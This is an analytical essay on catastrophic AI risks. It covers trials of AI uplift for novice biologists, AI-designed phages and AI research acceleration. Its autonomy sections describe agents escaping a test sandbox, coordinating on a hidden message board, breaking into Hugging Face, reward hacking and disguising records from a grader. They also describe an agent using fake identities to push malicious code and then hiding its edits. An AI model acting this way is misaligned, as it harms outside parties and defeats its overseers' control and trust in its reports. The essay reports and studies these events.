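By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that ability to get results in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

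The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one widely used in gene therapy. Participants got a description of each goal but no instructions for reaching it.

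The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group did better on all but the last step in assembling DNA. Models apparently helped beginners start and get further, but didn't help many more of them finish.

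Participants with models found them less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

Other laboratory evidence is weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. The results were consistent with some uplift, but the pilot had about ten participants, too few to measure it. UK AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the heavier users may have been more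 persistent, and Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture, the only task where they checked for one.

### What the null result can and cannot exclude

The mid-2025 models in the trial did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, which rules out some of the more dramatic fears about those models. Of the 77 people who had the models, a well-equipped laboratory and eight weeks, 73 failed to complete the core tasks.

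The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Far fewer people succeeded in each group, and with only nine successes in total, chance could easily hide a real difference. The confidence interval includes a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

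Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But the estimate fits the pattern in the smaller steps, and a modest benefit is a better reading of the trial than no benefit.

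Trials can also miss rare successes. They can measure a model's effect on the average participant, but an attack needs only one unusually capable person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unaided novice in 1,000 could make a dangerous virus, and that a model raises this to one in 200. The danger from novices would be five times as great, but a trial with 77 people in each group would probably have no successes in either.

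The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and let people work on tasks separately, all of which made success easier. But they banned study outside the sessions and help from other people, and an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The biggest limitation may be the models' age. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants must first choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which requires no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to produce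 the right DNA, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

According to the notebooks, many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could have worked. Counting only those participants raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given bad advice. The 29 may have been the most careful people in the group, so better advice might not have helped the rest as much as these figures suggest. Still, some of the apparent lack of skill was due to the models' bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with newer models could well find a larger effect.

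### Viruses designed by AI

The trials with novices concern known agents. The best-known evidence about new ones comes from bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete phage genomes and published the results in *Science* in August 2026. This was the first reported work of its kind, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

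The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The team generated thousands of candidate genomes and selected nearly 300. They built 285 of them, and 16 produced working phages. Some of the 16 beat phiX174, the natural phage the work was based on, in direct competition. A mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174.

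People did much of this work. Igiogbe (2026) explains in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that the researchers started from a natural template, gave the model a relatively long stretch of DNA to continue, and chose the most promising designs. They then assembled the genomes inside bacteria and watched for new phages. Biologists have studied phiX174 for about ninety years, so the team knew which 11 genes a working design needed. A less experienced group, or one working on a less familiar virus, would have had a much weaker basis for choosing designs.

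Eukaryote, a blogger with some academic experience of phages, goes further in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) and denies that the viruses are really novel. The researchers had given the model extra training on close relatives of the virus they wanted. Eukaryote compares this to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line, and calling the slightly altered result original poetry.

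The experiment fell well short of inventing a virus from nothing, as Eukaryote says, but a virus doesn't have to be very original to be dangerous. The mixture of new phages overcame the bacteria's resistance even though all of them were based on a familiar design. Likewise, a variant of a known human virus would be dangerous if it escaped existing immunity.

Testing is a bigger obstacle for an attacker. About 94% of the genomes the team built did not work, and the team found the ones that did by trying them on bacteria, which is quick and safe. There is no similarly quick and safe way to test how well a virus spreads among people. The phage study therefore supports the view that AI can help skilled teams design new viruses, but it provides little evidence that they could identify which designs were dangerous.

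The same research may also save lives. In November 2026, scientists said they had used AI-designed phages to treat a person with a life-threatening bacterial infection, which Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medicine breakthrough* (2026) describes as the first such treatment. In a commentary published with the *Science* paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University asked for mandatory screening of DNA orders rather than an end to the research.

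### Hands-on skill, materials and intent

Many critics accept that models know a great deal of biology but doubt that a lack of knowledge is what stops people from making biological weapons. An attacker also needs laboratory skill, the right materials and the desire to kill many people. Some forecasters seem to agree that laboratory skill is only part of the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a repeat of the 153-person trial found a fivefold uplift.

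Panjabi, who helped plan the White House's response to possible pandemics, puts most weight on the physical obstacles. A model can write a research protocol, but somebody still has to obtain synthetic DNA and equipment and find a laboratory to grow a virus in. Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet removed these obstacles. The novice trial could not test the obstacles, because the organisers supplied almost everything the participants needed.

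The argument about skill is less secure. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue that critics use "tacit knowledge", the term for know-how that is hard to write down, to cover abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

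The laboratory trial supports them in part. More than half of the people without models learned to keep human cells alive, which the organisers had expected beginners to find much harder. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so basic skills were not enough for most people to make even a harmless virus in eight weeks. Those who failed often lacked the ability to choose correctly or to work out what had gone wrong.

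AI agents may be able to supply some of that judgement. UK AISI reports that the best models of 2025 scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments, and that some could also diagnose problems from photographs. A novice who can photograph a dish of dying cells and get a reliable explanation needs a mentor less. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, so they missed this kind of help.

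Agents can also plan a series of experiments. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could propose laboratory experiments, analyse the results and revise its ideas. The model found improvements to an existing procedure for copying DNA. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. It argues that older tests, which use tidy images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A model that does well on those tests could still mislead a beginner who shows it a blurred photograph.

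Automated laboratories could weaken the barrier of manual skill more directly. A "cloud laboratory" carries out experiments for remote customers, largely with robots, so the customer may not need to do any laboratory work by hand. An AI agent could in principle write the instructions, read the results and order the next experiment. However, the company that owns the robots can check its customers and refuse their orders, so it could still stop an unskilled attacker if it screens carefully.

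So far this reply is mostly a forecast. Panjabi lists signs that would show the barriers giving way, including a person without advanced expertise using AI to solve experimental problems that once required expert judgement, and a dangerous AI-generated sequence reaching a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory. He presents these as signs to watch for, not as events that have happened. The reply is more convincing about obstacles that good advice can overcome, since models already advise well, than about access to materials.

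Intent is the hardest of the three to study. Many criminals want money, which is why AI-assisted cybercrime is already common, but very few people want to start a pandemic that could also kill their own families. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that Anthropic's September 2026 report settled whether anyone would try to misuse AI in biology. Anthropic described five cases of biological misuse and banned the accounts. In one case, a researcher was studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals.

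Those cases are weaker evidence of intent than NTI suggests. The users included researchers whose work could have had a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic says that beneficial and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart. Someone who studies how bird flu adapts to mammals may hope to prevent a pandemic. The cases show that people bring risky biological work to AI models, but not that any of them planned an attack. Still, only one person has to be willing to release a contagious pathogen, so the rarity of such people is less reassuring than it would be for a weapon that kills a few people at a time.

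## The case that AI acting on its own is the most important risk

The argument for putting autonomy risk first starts with the point that a misaligned model can do damage even when the people using it want something harmless. A criminal who breaks into a company with a model's help, or a terrorist who makes a virus with one, has to want the result. The rarity of would-be mass murderers therefore doesn't protect against autonomy risk, and neither does banning malicious users.

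A misaligned model could also make the cyber and biological risks worse. Developers use software filters to stop models from helping with attacks, and AI now does much of the writing and testing of software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests about biology. If a model that maintains the filter takes a shortcut and the filter then blocks only 90, ten times as many dangerous requests get through, even though users are sending the same requests as before. Automated research would add to the danger even without such faults, since models would get better at hacking and biology sooner and defenders would have less time to prepare.

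Some faults might also be impossible to correct later. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a company that uses a faulty model to train and test the next one may pass the fault on, and may then depend on the same models to find it. Recursive self-improvement usually means a loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain alignment still is. The blogger Mowshowitz is far more pessimistic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and expects that if self-improvement arrives as early as 2027, it will probably kill everyone. That would be worse than any pandemic, but it is one writer's expectation and no experiment can test it directly.

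### Misaligned action inside powerful organisations

Misaligned action is most dangerous where agents have a lot of access and little supervision. An organisation might let agents work on its internal systems in such numbers and at such speed that people can read only a fraction of what they do. Training may have rewarded these agents for getting results, sometimes through shortcuts that nobody noticed. An agent that meets an obstacle may then get around it in a way its operators would have forbidden. If the monitoring misses this, the agent keeps any access it gained. An AI company has more to lose than most organisations, because its agents may be working on the next model or on the safeguards themselves.

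METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that the agents these companies used internally plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing about it. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once a company is trying to remove it, so the finding was much weaker than a prediction that companies would lose control. But within four months, agents at OpenAI were coordinating for days without the knowledge of the leaders responsible for stopping such activity.

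### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test in which a model must use a known software flaw to break into a target and retrieve a secret string. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment with no direct route to the internet.

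Some of the 898 tasks in the set OpenAI used appear to have been impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They discovered that they could pass notes to each other through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets.

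The agents got onto the internet through flaws in the same internal service. They found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to get into the company's systems. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

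| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs get onto the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team sees some of this activity. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity knocks out the package service. OpenAI finds that they have administrator-level control and repairs the service. |
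| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI took twelve days to recognise what its agents were doing on the internet, and did so four days after the victim announced the attack. The first warning signs were almost eight weeks old by then. Sabin (2026) reported for Axios, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. The repairs of early July also matter for the claim that misaligned AI might be hard to correct. OpenAI's engineers removed the agents' access and blocked the routes they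 knew about, but agents found another way out the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. Its figures support blaming impossible tasks, since tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Training had made matters worse. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found many examples of reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original and copied it, and was rewarded for the result. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure more and more often. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of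 its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved honestly.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They agreed with OpenAI that the agents were trying to cheat but disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the secret string for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they expected the grader to read their records and reject any string obtained dishonestly, and they spent days looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate. The grader would apparently have accepted the strings anyway.

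METR's version is more worrying because an agent that falsifies its records interferes with people's ability to supervise it, which is more serious than breaking a rule by stealing an answer. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents managed to misrepresent some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Some agents also took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the group, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Many joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

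OpenAI's findings on tampering are more reassuring. The company reports little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers, and says that none of the tampering it observed with agents' records of their actions changed the logs its graders and monitors saw. The two accounts are not fully consistent, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. METR studied only agents that had joined the message board, so its 7% figure is not an estimate for all the agents in the test. Its researchers also left much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

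Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone knew where it had come from. Its blog post described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). By the time OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. A Chinese open-weight model helped with the company's defence (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency", including the release of details that other companies could study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*).

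OpenAI published a detailed technical account of the break-in in August and has since tightened the security of its research systems. At first it treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. But in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

### AISI's agents on the live internet

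Days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI had its own incident. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. Like OpenAI, it had switched off the developers' filters, but it had also deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. No agent escaped from its test environment or attacked AISI's systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

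In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

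The rate of nine runs out of 43, about one in five, is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another.

AISI's explanation is similar to OpenAI's. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because it had not seemed necessary. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and models that think they are in a test may act differently.

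The British incident makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's mistake. AISI is a government body, it used a different test, and most of the trouble came from a model that OpenAI had not built. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the outside investigators, calls that attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The claim that it was a major warning is easier to support than the claim that it might be the last, since the AISI incident was another warning within two weeks.

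### How far AI is speeding up AI research

The more of a researcher's job models can do, the sooner automated research could outpace human supervision. Models already write and run much of the code. To do the whole job, they also need what researchers call taste, the judgement to choose worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results correctly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the part of taste that concerns experiments. It has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, carries them out and reports the results. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experienced researchers to work under the same conditions, with at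 least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If that rate continued for another year, a multiplier of 2.3 would grow to about 37.

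There are good reasons not to extend the line that far. Recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones, but their final scores have improved far more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The problems also came with a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

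None of the 540 official solutions that TasteVal classified contained a truly new idea. This does not show that models lack something human researchers have, because the human experts invented nothing either, and 92% of their solutions used or combined known methods without changing them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. It is still unclear whether models could supply the new ideas that faster progress might eventually require. TasteVal also does not test how well models choose problems. TasteVal is therefore strong evidence that models can do an important part of a researcher's job, but weaker evidence that they could replace the researcher.

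Evidence from inside a company is more direct, but much of it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

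Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's estimates range from well below a doubling to well above it, so both positions are reasonable.

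A separate sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

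In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki wants developers to use the measure as a shared basis for safety limits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February (e^0.022 ≈ 1.02) and has risen by about 17% a year since (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

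The loss figures do not show that AI caused the fast decline. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by an anonymous forum user, argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of human research took effect at once. If so, the decline should slow when that backlog runs out, whereas it should continue or speed up if AI research agents are responsible. Less than a year of data is too little to tell, so the loss figures are much weaker evidence of automated research than METR's work at Anthropic. As Kaplan notes, the figures also leave out the second stage of training, in which models learn to carry out tasks.

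AI could speed up AI research without causing runaway progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop with three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, each link has to be strong enough. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link has become much stronger. The second is less certain because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a shortage of chips could slow progress later even though it has not prevented a doubling so far. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than before, but still considers an explosive acceleration "far from inevitable".

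Even a doubling would matter for safety, because it could halve the time testers have to examine each model before the next one arrives.

### Whether serious harm requires a lasting goal

A sceptic can accept everything that happened in July and still doubt that it is strong evidence of catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to pass tests. Neither OpenAI nor AISI attributes their behaviour to hostility or a desire for power, and both had switched off protections that ordinary users' models have. OpenAI later found that running models with the instructions and software it gives to customers could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. To take control away from people, a model would seem to need a goal that it kept in many different situations, hid while people were watching and defended against correction, which is much more than a strong urge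 to finish its task. Anthropic rated the risk from its own models "very low" in February largely because it saw no sign of such goals.

Proponents of this view reply that an agent's motive makes little difference to its victim. Hugging Face lost control of part of its systems to agents that were only pursuing a better score, and a hostile group of hackers might have taken much the same route. No one had instructed the agent in AISI's tests to use deception, which AISI describes as a by-product of pursuing the task. The same could happen with a legitimate goal. An agent that has to keep a factory running or finish an experiment by Friday also has a reason to get around obstacles, and obstacles such as broken tools and missing files are common in ordinary work.

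Safeguards are not a complete defence. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone else has them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its research systems often lack the protections it gives customers. The hundredfold reduction is also a preliminary result from one test. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have taken part. Those seven might never have found one another, so the real improvement could be greater than a hundredfold. But a company that runs millions of agents cannot assume that rare behaviour will stay harmless.

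The incidents also suggest that behaviour can persist without a lasting goal. Each of OpenAI's agents had its own short task, but what they learned stayed on the message board, and new agents took over the work. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the company's research systems. AISI's agent similarly left instructions for its successors. The behaviour persisted through shared files and accounts, so no single model had to carry a plan from one task to the next.

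The sceptic has a stronger case on severity. People eventually stopped all of these agents. OpenAI shut down the research model by July 25, and neither organisation's account suggests that the model tried to prevent this. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has little reason to continue once the test is over, whereas an agent with a lasting goal of its own might hide, copy itself or wait. The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable agents will sometimes cause unintended harm, but they offer little support for the claim that agents would cause a disaster people could not end. If the risks are ranked by the harm done so far, the criminals who stole data from about 200 companies through a single software provider have a stronger claim to first place.

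Automated research could narrow that gap, because a bad habit can outlast the model that first learned it. OpenAI's training process rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions, and the habit grew as training continued. When the company shut down the research model, it also stopped the models derived from it. People could still find the pattern in the records. If agents designed the training and people could check only a small part of it, rewarded shortcuts could build up over several generations of models before anyone noticed. This could happen even if none of those models had a lasting goal.

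## The case against ranking these three risks first

People who put cyber, biological or autonomy risk first mostly agree that the danger comes from what models can do and is worst in these three categories. Some critics reply that models add little to what attackers already have. Others say that the list omits more likely harms, or that its categories overlap too much to rank.

### How much models add to what attackers already have

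The marginal-risk objection is that restricting a new model would prevent little harm if attackers could do nearly as much with search engines, older software and rival models.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed case against ranking these risks first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect models to keep improving, but think the main defences against misuse belong outside the models.

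Their best example comes from a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. A fuzzer, for instance, runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to find ones that make it crash. Attackers could download such tools for free, but so could defenders, who also had better access to their own systems. Security improved, and governments didn't have to restrict the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models are a real improvement on fuzzers, but doubt that this justifies extraordinary government powers.

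Critics of this ranking also doubt that a model can be made impossible to misuse. If a user asks for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email will be used to advertise a shop or to trick an employee into giving up a password. Email filters and browser warnings have a better chance of stopping the attack because they work where it reaches the victim.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, makes this kind of argument about autonomy. He blames recent failures in AI companies' tests on faults in the test environments, which he says years-old security standards would have prevented. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did exploit ordinary software flaws, but they escaped again after OpenAI made repairs, so the old standards might not have been enough.

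The comparison with fuzzers is weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer only finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is useful and build an attack from it. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, had suggested that the model might be little more than an older one tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. AISI's later tests, in which Mythos far exceeded the previous trend, are strong evidence against this. Newport's advice to discount companies' claims until someone independent has checked them is still sensible.

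Slow institutions can also be a reason to worry more about models. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated its software. An attacker with an AI agent doesn't need a committee's approval or next year's budget. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption by businesses does nothing to slow down an attacker. They were answering Thompson (2026), who agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI will change the job market slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs but calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk.

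The early internet is a less reassuring precedent than fuzzers. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, see a parallel with that period but think the stakes are higher now because societies depend far more on computers. The IMF worries less about new types of attack than about scale, because banks share so much technology that one weakness can expose many of them at once. An attack can therefore add a lot of harm even if it uses only old techniques.

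Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, rejects the claim that models add little to hacking, and thinks attackers currently have the advantage. But Rescorla favours defences outside the models. People can download open-weight models and remove the safety training with little loss of ability, and a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

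Rescorla asks whether a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers from building biological and chemical weapons, and how much of that knowledge models can supply. The answer varies between weapons. In one past experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources, but a real attacker would still have needed the nuclear material. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easy to get, but the laboratory work can be difficult and dangerous, so a model's advice might matter more for these weapons. Even so, the marginal-risk objection is stronger in biology than in hacking, because the 153-person laboratory trial, which tested models that are now old, found no clear benefit from using them.

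Acting on the objection would shift money and attention from the models to the likely targets of attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, more rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They oppose treating capable models like nuclear weapons, whose spread governments try to prevent. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent material, so they think restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

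A few months could still matter to a hospital that needs to repair its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing models well before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument is a good reason to spend more on defence, but it doesn't show that the risks are small.

The argument also depends on AI progress staying fairly continuous. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement might cause. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, which is a warning sign but not yet a discontinuity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer some evidence against a discontinuity. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers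 "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Both findings could be right, since an agent that writes poor papers can still save researchers a lot of time.

### Harms the list leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that more ordinary harms may deserve priority. Their examples include job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones". The ordinary harms can arise from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests, even if no one plans an attack and no model disobeys.

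Fraud is the clearest example of a harm already happening. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after criminals used a fake version of her daughter, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs to someone imitating a business partner's voice. Criminals can do this without breaking into a computer, so testing a model's hacking ability doesn't measure this risk. But two cases don't show how common such fraud is.

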